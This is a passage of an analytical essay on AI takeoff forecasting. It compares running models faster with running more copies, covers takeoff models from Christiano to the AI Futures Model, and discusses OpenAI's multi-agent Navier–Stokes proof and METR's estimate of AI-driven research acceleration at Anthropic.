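Steinhardt also estimated that a developer could make a model *k*² times as fast by dividing the work among more chips, but the same hardware would then produce only 1/*k* as many tokens in total. Each fast copy would therefore need as much hardware as *k*³ normal ones. With *k* = 5, a developer could replace 125 copies with one that runs 25 times as fast. If the model already worked at five times human speed, the faster copy would work at 125 times human speed and do a day's thinking in under 12 minutes.

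He thought this would work up to a speed-up of at least 100 times. Erdil's later model includes the delay in sending messages between chips. In that model, the delay makes the exchange stop working long before that point on H100s. Running Llama 3 70B on 26 chips instead of two makes it only five times as fast.

When Anthropic launched fast mode in February 2026, it charged six times the normal price per token (Willison, 2026). The price fell to twice the normal rate in May with Claude Opus 4.8 and stayed there for Opus 5.5, according to claudefa.st's *Fast mode*, an unofficial guide. By Steinhardt's formula, running a model 2.5 times as fast should multiply the cost per token by about 1.6. The current multiple of two is not far above that, although prices also depend on what customers will pay.

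Hanson expected speed to be much cheaper for emulated human brains, which he calls "ems". In *The Age of Em* (2016), he argues that the cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed, from about a millionth to a million times human speed. An em that thinks twice as fast costs twice as much per hour and the same per thought. In *Fast Em Bosses*, an earlier post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he explained that neurons are so slow that hardware could run every one of them much faster before reaching the limits of electronic circuits. Hanson expected each further gain above a million times human speed to cost more, up to a maximum of perhaps a billion times.

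A language model has much less room to get faster. Generating a token already involves about 320 rounds of messages, each taking a few millionths of a second, whereas neurons send about a hundred signals a second. If Hanson is right, speed and copies can be traded for each other in ems, as the formula assumes. Nobody has built an em, so his range of speeds is a theoretical estimate.

Even for ems, trading speed for more copies stops working at very low speeds. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains that a slow em needs less computing power but just as much memory. If memory makes up 1% of the cost of an em at human speed, slowing the em down a hundredfold cuts its total cost to about 2% of the original. Half of that is memory, so slowing it further saves little.

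Communication delays seem longer to faster minds. Hanson calculates that brain emulations running at 1,000 times human speed must be within 15 kilometres of each other to talk without a noticeable delay. At a million times human speed, the limit would be about 15 metres.

### Fifty times the speed or fifty copies

The computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that speeding up one part of a job helps only as much as the other parts allow. If a fraction *f* of a project is thinking and the thinking becomes *s* times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

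1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f* / *s*)

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with 90 days of thinking and 10 of waiting for equipment and deliveries. A mind that thinks 50 times faster finishes the thinking in 1.8 days, so the project takes 11.8 days and is about 8.5 times faster overall. Even infinitely fast thinking could not reduce it below 10 days.

Fifty copies at normal speed do less. They try some of the same ideas, wait for each other's results and spend time explaining what they have found. Economists call this loss the "stepping-on-toes" effect, and write the useful output of *n* researchers as *n*^λ, where λ (lambda) is at most 1. With λ = 0.5, fifty copies get through the thinking only about seven times as fast as one:

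| | Thinking | Whole project |
|---|---|---|
| One mind, 50 times faster | 50 times as fast | 8.5 times as fast |
| 50 copies, λ = 1 | 50 | 8.5 |
| 50 copies, λ = 0.7 | 15 | 6.3 |
| 50 copies, λ = 0.5 | 7 | 4.4 |
| 50 copies, λ = 0.3 | 3 | 2.6 |

The waiting narrows the gap between speed and copies. The fast mind finishes the thinking seven times as fast as fifty copies with λ = 0.5, but it finishes the whole project only about twice as fast.

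If speed and copies cost the same, as Hanson expects for ems, someone in a hurry has little reason to prefer copies of the same mind. His examples favour speed when tasks depend heavily on each other. Two ems could do two related tasks and talk from time to time, or one em at twice the speed could do both. The single em has to switch between tasks and may be less suited to one of them, but it doesn't have to explain anything to a colleague. Hanson suggests that a single very fast em might write all the parts of a large software project, or fill a thousand management posts in the same organisation.

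Copies of a language model duplicate some of each other's work, so they outdo one fast copy only if the same compute can run enough of them. On Steinhardt's terms, a developer can run either *k*³ copies at normal speed or one copy *k*² times faster. The copies get more thinking done if (*k*³)^λ is greater than *k*², which is true whenever λ is above two-thirds. For example, when *k* is 5, the 125 copies do the work of about 29 normal researchers if λ is 0.7 and about 11 if it is 0.5, while the fast copy does the work of 25.

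The fall in the price of fast mode also changed which was the better buy. In February 2026, a customer paid six times as much per token and got 2.5 times as many tokens an hour, so an hour of fast output cost as much as an hour of output from 15 normal copies. With λ = 0.5, the 15 copies would have done the work of 3.9, against 2.5 for the fast one. At twice the normal price, fast mode costs only as much as five copies, which do the work of 2.2. Speed now wins, if narrowly. (The calculation ignores what customers pay for input.)

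The value of λ depends on the kind of work. It is close to 1 for marking separate exam papers, where copies do not get in each other's way, and close to 0 when each step needs the one before. Copies of one model may duplicate each other's work more than human colleagues do, because they tend to have the same ideas. But they can share results efficiently. A forum post, *Before smart AI there will be many mediocre or specialized*, suggests that an AI could split into ten copies to investigate ten lines of thought. Since models read in parallel, one copy could then read all ten reports in little more time than it needs for one.

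Copies can also save time when success depends partly on luck. In *LLMs can be faster*, Gwern suggests running several short chains of thought at once and picking the best. This is faster than making the same attempts one after another, provided that picking the best one is quick.

### Experiments that take calendar time

The 90% in Amdahl's formula was only an example, and many scientists spend most of a project waiting for experiments. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, made this objection to predictions of a sudden singularity in *Thinkism* (2008), a post on his blog The Technium. "Thinkism" is his name for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He argued that nobody can find out how cells age just by reading and thinking about all the existing papers. That takes experiments, and thinking faster doesn't speed up a cell's metabolism. Physicists a thousand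 times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Faster computers can speed up a simulation of a cell, but biologists still have to check it against real cells, which takes calendar time.

If a project is 90% waiting and 10% thinking, infinitely fast thinking makes it only 11% faster. It doubles the pace if the two take equal time, and multiplies it by a hundred if waiting takes up 1% of the time. Kelly accepted that a very intelligent machine would accelerate science, and hoped it would do so significantly, but he claimed that the results would not arrive within a day or a year of the machine's appearance.

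*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, lists four ways to get experimental results sooner: make the experiments faster, get more information from each, run many at once, and choose the most useful ones first. It describes a robotic system that tests 1,536 chemical compounds at a time, using 23 billionths of a litre of each. It also suggests making experiments smaller. A physicist could drop a grain of diamond in a microscopic vacuum chamber thousands of times while another prepared one drop from the Leaning Tower of Pisa.

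Running experiments in parallel has the same limitation as running minds in parallel. The robot can test 1,536 compounds in the time it takes to test one, but it cannot learn the effects of ten years of treatment in less than ten years. Suppose a biologist needs ten rounds of experiments, each based on the results of the last. If every round takes four weeks of thinking and two weeks of growing cells, the project takes 60 weeks. Thinking 50 times faster shortens it to about 21 weeks, nearly all of them spent growing cells. If the biologist could also choose experiments well enough to need only three rounds, the project would take about six weeks. Extra speed allows more thought about each choice, but cutting ten rounds to three may require a more capable mind.

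*Think Twice* cites history as evidence that people often have the information they need long before they use it. Craftsmen had lenses for more than two thousand years before anyone used a microscope to discover cells, and the ancient Romans had everything they needed to make a hot-air balloon. These examples support the case for capability more than the case for speed, because many generations had plenty of time to think about lenses and still missed the microscope.

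Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, took a position between Kelly and his critics in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He borrowed the idea of marginal returns from economics. An air force with plenty of pilots but too few planes gains little from another pilot, and in the same way more intelligence helps only until something else runs short. He lists five things that might:

- The outside world moves at its own speed, and many experiments have to follow one another.
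- Data may be missing, as in particle physics.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead.
- Laws, ethics and people's habits rule out or delay some actions.
- Physical laws set absolute limits.

Amodei imagined millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thought such a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could make major discoveries in biology at least ten times as fast as people do now. Such discoveries come roughly once a year, often as new tools such as a way of editing genes, and together they arguably drive more than half of all progress in the field. The same few researchers often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than lengthy trial and error. Many could also have been made earlier. Biologists had known about the bacterial system behind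 CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize that it could be used for general gene editing.

That delay is good evidence of a missing idea, though biologists needed some of those years for experiments to show what the system does in bacteria. Amodei's case for copies also depends on the claim that most of these discoveries are independent of one another. If so, different groups of copies can work on a hundred of them at once, and each can take years without delaying the others. A drug that needs five years of trials would still take five years, but many more drugs could be in trials at the same time.

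Amodei also expected intelligence to make some of the limits avoidable eventually, for example by allowing tests on cells to replace animal experiments. In an online discussion, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, one reader thought he had underestimated this effect, and doubted that anyone could be confident that the remaining bottlenecks were unavoidable. Neither had to prove whether they could be avoided, so the disagreement is mostly about what to assume until that is known.

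Copies also have an advantage over a single fast mind when dealing with people. A million copies can hold a million conversations at once. One copy running a million times faster would spend nearly all its time waiting for people to finish their sentences, unless it too held a million conversations at once. Steinhardt calculated that a million copies learning at human speed and pooling what they learned would gain about 2,500 years of experience a day.

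### The slow corporation

AI research might suffer less from Kelly's objection, because its experiments run on computers. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland ask how much faster an AI company would improve its algorithms if AIs replaced all its researchers. They compare three imaginary companies:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
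|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Ability | Nobody above today's median | The usual mixture | Everyone world-class |
| Total computing power | 10 million H100-years | The same | The same |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company with 200,000 AI researchers who each work 50 times as fast as a human for one calendar year. Few people have a clear intuition about such a company, so Greenblatt and Lifland start with SlowCorp, whose staff have a week to use a year's worth of computing. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp, an ordinary company, would match SlowCorp's progress in a tenth of a year or less. If losing that much time and talent slows a company at least tenfold, gaining as much should speed it up by a similar factor. Greenblatt's best guess is that AutomatedCorp would progress about 20 times as fast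 as NormalCorp.

The comparison allows for diminishing returns from adding researchers who work in parallel. SlowCorp has a fifth of NormalCorp's staff, while AutomatedCorp has 50 times NormalCorp's staff. The two increases in staff have about the same effect if λ, the exponent on workforce size, is 0.7 for the smaller workforces and only 0.3 for the larger ones, since 5^0.7 and 50^0.3 are both a little over 3. Most of AutomatedCorp's advantage in this calculation therefore comes from speed, because 50 times as many researchers multiply output by about three, while 50 times the working time multiplies it by up to 50.

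Current AI may be close to that factor of 50 for speed. Greenblatt and Lifland count a factor of three for working around the clock, plus some gain from leaving easy tasks to faster, weaker models. By Steinhardt's rough measure, Claude Opus 5 in fast mode already thinks 16 times as fast as a human, which makes 48 times if it never stops. But the thought experiment also requires an AI as able as the best researchers, and Opus 5 is not there yet.

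The argument's weak point is its assumption that adding research labor speeds progress as much as removing it slows progress. In Greenblatt and Lifland's wheat example, a farm with a hundredth of its usual water grows far less wheat, but a hundred times the usual water hardly helps because the farm runs out of land. NormalCorp may likewise have roughly as many researchers as its computers can keep busy. If so, SlowCorp would waste much of its computing power, and AutomatedCorp would have far more ideas than it could test.

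They answer that AI researchers kept making progress as the computing power they used grew more than ten-million-fold between 2012 and 2025. A reader replied in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D* (2025) that the bottleneck might be the number of experiments close to the largest size anyone can afford. That number has not grown in the same way, because the largest experiments have grown too. If the reader is right, the history of computing power does not show that researchers can do without more experiments.

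Greenblatt and Lifland also imagine aliens who think 50 times slower than humans and are no better at AI research than today's median researcher. To the aliens, an ordinary human company would look much like AutomatedCorp, and they could use the wheat argument to conclude, wrongly, that it would make little difference. The wheat argument therefore needs evidence that today's companies in particular are close to the limit, but the example does not show that they are far from it.

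AutomatedCorp has no more computing power than NormalCorp, so to make 20 years of progress in one year, it must learn 20 times as much from each hour of computing. It also has to use about a fifth of its chips to run its researchers. They think 50 times faster than humans, but their experiments run no faster. Greenblatt and Lifland ask readers not to treat the year as 50 years of time for experiments. To the researchers, a one-hour test seems to last two days, and a month of training more than four years. By Amdahl's law, a twentyfold speed-up is possible only if such unavoidable waits take up less than 5% of NormalCorp's year.

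### Ten thousand agents for 88 hours

Mathematics research doesn't require physical experiments, and a computer can check a finished proof. In 2023, Steinhardt predicted that fast, numerous models would have their greatest effect in mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI tried using many fast models for mathematics on a very large scale.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company's agents solved a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. They proved that a fluid that starts at rest, under a smooth outside force, can reach infinite speed in a finite time. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once, and it found the proof 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first agents. Turning the proof into a form that a computer could check took another 17 hours.

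The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on this problem. That averages about 41 tokens a second for each of 10,000 agents over 88 hours, slightly slower than Claude Opus 5 at its normal speed. At Steinhardt's rate for human thought, the total is about 500 years of continuous thinking, but the longest chain of thought an agent could have completed at that average speed is about 18 days. Nearly all of the acceleration therefore came from the number of copies.

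One agent writing 41 tokens a second would have needed 100 years to write the 130 billion tokens that the 10,000 agents wrote in 88 hours. To match their time, it would have had to write 410,000 tokens a second, 24 times as many as the Taalas chip manages with a very small model. Even on Steinhardt's generous terms, OpenAI could have exchanged its 10,000 agents for one only about 460 times as fast as each of them, which would have taken 11 weeks to write that many tokens. It could have finished before the 10,000 only if having no other agents to duplicate or wait for had cut the thinking it needed to less than a twentieth of theirs.

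OpenAI took several steps to limit duplication. It asked some groups of agents to prove that the flow always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down. It encouraged the groups to try different approaches, then used its coding agent, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on to others. The agents sent 2.7 million messages, about one for every 48,000 tokens they wrote. Each agent sent a message every 20 minutes on average and otherwise worked alone.

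The cost was modest for such a result. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that company executives put it in the "millions of dollars". Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens the agents wrote on all the problems they attempted would have cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. The tokens for Navier–Stokes alone would have cost $6.5 million.

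The agents also had a more capable model than anyone outside OpenAI could use, and the company switched them to a better version of it partway through. Earlier, nearly 100 agents had taken about 50 hours to solve a related problem about fluids without viscosity, and OpenAI gave their solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes. The larger effort used about 176 times as many agent-hours, but the two problems differ too much in difficulty to estimate λ by comparing them. Estimating λ would require a second attempt at the same problem, with the same model and starting information but only 1,000 agents. OpenAI's account describes no such attempt, so it is unclear whether the other 9,000 agents saved hours or months.

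## How takeoff models represent speed and capability

Forecasters who model takeoff have to decide how much speed, the number of copies and capability each contribute, usually without an experiment that separates their effects. Most of the main models since 2018 leave out at least one of the three or merge it with another, and this choice can determine whether a model predicts explosive growth.

### Takeoff measured by economic output

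In a 2018 essay, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, defined slow and fast takeoff by the growth of the world economy. In a slow takeoff, world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. In a fast takeoff, the first one-year doubling happens without a complete four-year doubling before it. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. At the roughly 3% growth of recent decades, output takes about 23 years to double.

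The definition measures output, not thinking. Output might double because companies run billions of copies of an AI that does mediocre clerical work, because a few machines think extremely fast, or because one machine invents a very cheap source of energy. Brown's human-level machine that runs a million times too slowly would have no effect on output, so its arrival would not count as the start of a takeoff under this definition.

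Christiano expected a slow takeoff, arguing that before anyone builds an incredibly capable AI, somebody will build a slightly less capable one with almost as large an effect. Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that a small difference in design can make a huge difference in effect. He estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human "brain tech", but they have had far less than 10% of humans' impact on the world. Christiano had already answered this example in his essay. He argued that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas developers try to make every AI as useful as they can, so usefulness should rise more smoothly. Yudkowsky replied that this simply assumes a smooth relation between a technology and its effects.

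He also expected output to lag behind capability. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes little, because design is no longer the main delay. If much of the economy is like this, machines could far exceed human ability while output grew at its usual pace, and the takeoff would show up late or never in Christiano's measure.

### Training compute and running compute

Tom Davidson, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, measured takeoff by the tasks AI can do. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), takeoff begins when AI can readily do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks, weighted by their value, and ends when AI can do all of them. His median estimate for the time between these two points was about three years.

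In Davidson's model, capability depends on "effective compute", the number of operations used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. As effective compute grows, AI can do more of the tasks. His central guess was that doing all of them would take 10^36 operations with the algorithms of 2020, and that doing the first 20% would take about a ten-thousandth of that. To go from 20% to all of them in three years, effective compute would have to grow about 22-fold each year.

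The number of copies depends on the computing power available for running the AI after training. If doing a task at human pace takes 10^15 operations a second, a company with 10^20 can do the work of 100,000 people. Davidson's model also assumes that developers can make up for some missing training by using more computing power to run the AI, up to a limit. Later experiments that gave small language models extra thinking time showed a similar limit.

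Davidson's model has no separate variable for serial speed. It gives the same result whether the 100,000 workers are that many copies at human speed or 1,000 copies at a hundred times human speed. For research, Davidson reduced the value of added labour to allow for duplicated work, using an exponent λ of 0.7, so a thousand times as much labour produces 126 times as much research. That reduction is reasonable for a thousand copies, but one researcher who thinks a thousand times faster has no colleagues whose work they might duplicate. If much of the new labour comes from greater speed, the model underestimates its effect.

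### The superhuman coder

AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025, includes speed in its definition of a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do all the coding involved in AI research as well as a company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 copies for each of its human research engineers using 5% of its computing power, and each copy must finish tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer. Speed here means time per task, which avoids the need to decide how many tokens equal a human thought. Together, the copies do at least 900 times as much coding as the human staff.

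Linksvayer's slow machine would not qualify as a superhuman coder, however good its code was, and neither would a brilliant coder too expensive to copy. The definition suits a forecast of when AI will transform AI research, because slow or expensive coders would not transform it. But a company may lack a superhuman coder because its AI is too unskilled, too slow or too expensive, and the definition does not distinguish between these reasons. Skill, speed and cost can improve at very different rates. The cost of solving a grid puzzle, for example, fell 390-fold in one year.

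A superhuman coder need not be good at choosing which experiments to run. A later milestone, the "superhuman AI researcher", adds that ability. In the forecast published with the scenario, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland guessed that the coder would make algorithms improve about five times as fast as human researchers alone, and the researcher about 25 times as fast. The 900-fold increase in coding yields only a fivefold gain because experiments still use computing power and humans still choose them. The increase from 5 to 25 comes largely from better judgement, which is a gain in capability.

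In their later AI Futures Model (2026), Lifland, Brendan Halstead, Alex Kastner and Kokotajlo built this separation into the equations. In simplified form:

software progress = experiments completed × value of each experiment

The number of experiments depends on coding labour and computing power. The value of each experiment depends on "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. More or faster coders help until there is no computing power left for more experiments. Better taste helps even then, as it did for the biologist who needed three rounds of experiments instead of ten. Speed and the number of copies are still not separated, because both count as coding labour.

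### A growth equation for AI research

Daniel Eth and Davidson took a simpler approach in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They asked what would happen once AIs could do all AI research, if the number of chips stayed the same and only software improved. Davidson, Basil Halperin, Tom Houlden and Anton Korinek continued this work in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026).

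The approach relies on an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe how research adds to technology. Ord writes it as

d*A*/d*t* = *δ* × *L*^λ × *A*^(1 − β)

In economics, *A* is the level of technology, but in the AI models it is computational efficiency, or how much AI labour a given amount of computing power provides. *L* is the amount of research labour and *δ* is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work, known as "stepping on toes", and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as people use up the easy ones. If the workforce never grows, *A* grows more slowly than exponentially for any β above zero.

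When AIs do the research, the workforce does grow. If *C* is the computing power devoted to research, then

*L* = *C* × *A*

Twice the efficiency gives twice as many researchers on the same chips. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

d*A*/d*t* = *δ* × *C*^λ × *A*^(1 + λ − β)

With *C* constant, this equation has the same form as Moravec's d*x*/d*t* = *x*^*p*. If λ is greater than β, the exponent is above 1 and efficiency reaches infinity in a finite time. If the exponent is below 1, growth is slower than exponential.

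Eth and Davidson express the same condition as a ratio, λ/β, which is roughly the number of times efficiency doubles in the long run for each doubling of research labour. If the ratio is 1.5, a doubling of labour leads to 1.5 doublings of efficiency, which provide 1.5 further doublings of labour, so growth speeds up. In 2024 Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated the ratio at about 0.8 for chess programs, which is below the threshold of 1, and about 1.4 for computer vision, which is above it.

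Such estimates depend on measuring software progress, which is hard. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates of that progress by nearly a factor of ten. It adds that much of the progress may come from better training data, though researchers had assumed it came from better algorithms. An error much smaller than a factor of ten could move the ratio across the threshold.

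The 2026 paper allows for several fields of research that help each other, which makes explosive growth easier. If the ratio is 0.75 for software and 0.4 for chips, neither field can cause an explosion alone. But when the two are combined, a doubling of research labour leads to 0.75 doublings of software efficiency and 0.4 doublings of computing power. Since labour is the product of the two, it doubles another 1.15 times, which is above the threshold. Moravec found the same effect in 1999 with the speed and number of computers. However, the equation doesn't account for the time it takes to manufacture the chips.

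Here is how the models represent each measure:

| | Speed | Copies | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano (2018) | Only through world output | Only through world output | Only through world output |
| Davidson (2023) | Not separate from copies | Computing power for running AI | Effective compute used in training |
| AI 2027 | 30 times the best engineer | 30 for each human engineer | Coding skill, with research judgement added later |
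| AI Futures Model | Part of coding labour | Part of coding labour | Coding skill and research taste |
| Eth and Davidson (2025), and the 2026 paper | Not separate from copies | Computing power × efficiency | Fixed at the level needed to do research |

### Copies or speed from the same efficiency

The equation treats every gain in efficiency as extra copies, but the owners could instead keep the number of copies the same and run each one faster. The following numbers are invented to show the difference. Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.8.

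If all the added efficiency goes into copies, the exponent is

1 + 0.6 − 0.8 = 0.8

If it goes into serial speed, the same researchers each work *A* times as fast. They do not get in each other's way any more than before, so λ does not reduce the gain. As long as nothing has to wait for experiments, research output per calendar year rises in proportion to *A*, and

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A* × *A*^(1 − β) = *A*^(2 − β)

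The exponent is now 1.2, and growth is explosive. Suppose that in both cases efficiency starts at 1 and is initially rising by 1 a year:

| Gain in efficiency | All of it spent on copies | All of it spent on speed |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 2.9 years | 1.8 years |
| 1,000-fold | 15 years | 3.7 years |
| 1,000,000-fold | 74 years | 4.7 years |
| Unlimited | Never | 5 years |

The two cases have the same chips, the same supply of ideas and equally capable researchers. How the owners use their efficiency hardly matters at first, but once the gain reaches a thousandfold, the difference is more than a decade.

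Real owners would get some of each. If speed rises as *A*^*a* and the number of copies as *A*^(1 − *a*), the exponent becomes

1 + *a* + λ × (1 − *a*) − β

With these values of λ and β, it is above 1 when *a* is more than one half, which means that a hundredfold gain in efficiency would have to make each copy more than ten times as fast. By Erdil's rule of thumb, a language model with a hundredth of the parameters generates tokens ten times as fast. If efficiency came entirely from making models smaller, *a* would therefore be exactly one half, and growth would be exponential. With λ at 0.7, *a* would only have to be more than a third, so the same reduction in model size would produce an explosion.

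Waiting for experiments changes the result again. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, co-author of the slow-corporation argument:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If research compute, the computing power that runs the experiments, stays fixed while the researchers become *A* times as fast, their output rises only as *A*^0.55. With β still at 0.8, the growth exponent falls from 1.2 to 0.75, and speed no longer causes an explosion.

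More efficient algorithms might also let the same chips run more experiments. If the number of experiments rises in proportion to *A*, Greenblatt's formula gives *A*^0.55 × *A*^0.45 = *A*, and the exponent is 1.2 again. But if the experiments that matter are those close to the largest size anyone can run, as one reader of the slow-corporation argument suggested, greater efficiency may make them bigger without increasing their number. So even with exact values of λ and β, predicting an explosion would require knowing how researchers use the extra efficiency.

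### A labour explosion

Ord points out that when *A* stands for efficiency, the growth equation describes "an efficiency explosion", or more precisely "a labour explosion", rather than an intelligence explosion. The AIs start out as good at research as a human and get no better, but by the end there are vastly more of them. Chalmers had called this a population explosion.

Ord thinks the modellers had a sensible reason for choosing efficiency, since it let them avoid having to measure intelligence. Nobody knows what it would mean for an AI to be twice as intelligent, but an AI is twice as efficient if it can do the same research with half the computing power.

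Whether progress looks steady or seems to be speeding up depends on the scale used to measure capability. In chess, players' strength is usually given as an Elo rating, and the ratings of chess programs have risen roughly in a straight line for decades. But each 400 points multiplies a player's odds of beating a fixed opponent by ten, so the same progress is exponential when measured by those odds. Ord sees no clear reason to prefer either scale. For many pairs of scales, including any quantity and its logarithm, the choice does not affect whether a curve reaches infinity in a finite time.

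Some measures of AI capability can become infinite without AI changing much. Ord compares METR's time horizon to an engineer's measure of how long a machine runs before it fails. An AI that never failed at tasks like those in the test would have an infinite time horizon, but it might still learn slowly or lack creativity.

Ord suggests that a labour explosion could nevertheless be a lower bound on what would happen. At any point the AIs could also work on becoming more intelligent, and the best course would presumably combine this with becoming more efficient. Having this extra option cannot slow progress if the AIs choose well. But the labour model is a lower bound only if its other assumptions hold. Progress could be slower than the model predicts if copies of one AI duplicate each other's work more than human researchers do, or if their research needs experiments that the chips cannot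 run.

The AI Futures Model includes some of what Ord finds missing, because research taste can improve in it. If the number of experiments stays constant and the value of each one rises as *A*^*m*, the exponent is 1 + *m* − β, with *m* replacing λ. If β is 0.8, growth is explosive when each doubling of efficiency makes experiments more than 1.74 times as valuable. This growth requires no extra copies or speed, because the efficiency goes into training a more capable model.

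Estimating *m* raises the problem of measuring intelligence again, although in a smaller form. Lifland and his colleagues based their scale for taste on the differences between typical and outstanding human researchers. That scale is a reasonable guide to an AI that has just matched the best human, but it is of little use for estimating the value of experiments chosen by a far more capable AI, which is the case that matters most for an intelligence explosion.

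### The acceleration at Anthropic

Between August and October 2026, METR spent 11 weeks examining whether this feedback had begun at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers reviewed internal data on computing power, staffing and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They considered this estimate very uncertain, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives their plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times.

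The estimate rests partly on an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's finding that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica notes that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if one includes models from other companies. METR also warned that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period, which would exaggerate the speedup.

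The doubling is in the pace of research. Faster thinking, more copies, better judgement or more computing power could each have caused it. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI.

Tadepalli disputes that share. If AI was making researchers more productive, Anthropic had a strong incentive to give them proportionally more computing power for experiments, rather than for training. By Greenblatt's formula, the extra experiments would also have contributed to the acceleration, and Tadepalli calculates that AI's share then falls below half.

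Estimating AI's contribution directly requires knowing how much it adds to researchers' work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers produced eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as before they had such tools. The company concedes that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would without AI. By October, users of the most capable internal model put the figure at around 12 times, according to The Indian Express. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. Staff had given them quickly in informal polls, and a gain for one employee does not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

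In July, METR (2026) published a calculation based on code output rather than polls. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and code and other work combine in the way economists often assume, eight times as much code multiplies a researcher's output by the square root of 8, or about 2.8. The calculation also assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some METR staff disagreed with the assumptions.

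Greenblatt's formula shows what such gains would do to the pace of progress. Suppose that the computing power for experiments and for training both kept growing at their old rates, and that half of earlier progress came from the growth in training compute. The one-half is only a round number:

| Research labour compared with no AI | Pace of software progress | Pace of all progress |
|---|---|---|
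| 2 times | 1.5 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 times | 2.1 times | 1.6 times |
| 8 times | 3.1 times | 2.1 times |
| 12 times | 3.9 times | 2.5 times |

METR's range is wide enough to include both the staff's twelvefold claim and a gain only a quarter as large, so its estimate gives little indication of how much labour AI was adding.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses a measure called "serial labor acceleration". It is four if the company would be equally happy keeping its AI or losing all of it and having its technical staff do everything, including meetings, four times as fast. The measure converts every kind of help into speed, so it doesn't show what kind of labour the AI contributed. Suppose one model writes in an hour the code that would have taken an engineer three weeks, while another suggests an experiment that makes three weeks of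 work unnecessary. The first model's speed and the second's good judgement count equally because both save three weeks.

The conversion is imperfect because people with AI choose different work. A reader commented on Redwood Research's blog that even greatly accelerated humans would write less code than humans with AI, because writing it by hand would still take them far more effort and they would spend the time on something else. For a similar reason, METR (2026) tried to separate gains in speed from gains in value in a survey of AI users. People may report saving a huge amount of time on tasks that AI does quickly but that they wouldn't have thought worth doing without it.

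Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was accelerating research mainly as an assistant, and less by contributing on its own. This suggests that speed and copies mattered most, because if humans were still choosing most of the experiments, much of the gain probably came from faster and more plentiful coding. METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions, which would depend more on the models' judgement, would soon play a larger role. But an assistant can also suggest good ideas, so the division of work between humans and AI is only a rough guide to whether the gain comes from speed or capability.

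The models' rising benchmark scores are also ambiguous. An agent can score higher because it has become more capable or because its owners let it think longer or try more often. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, and extra attempts help most on those. Separating the two explanations would require comparing new and old models at the same cost per task. METR could see the relevant data. Its list of sources, which thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, includes internal documents about autonomous research and the agents' spending on sample benchmark tasks. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's researchers had found most informative, because it might help other companies to accelerate.
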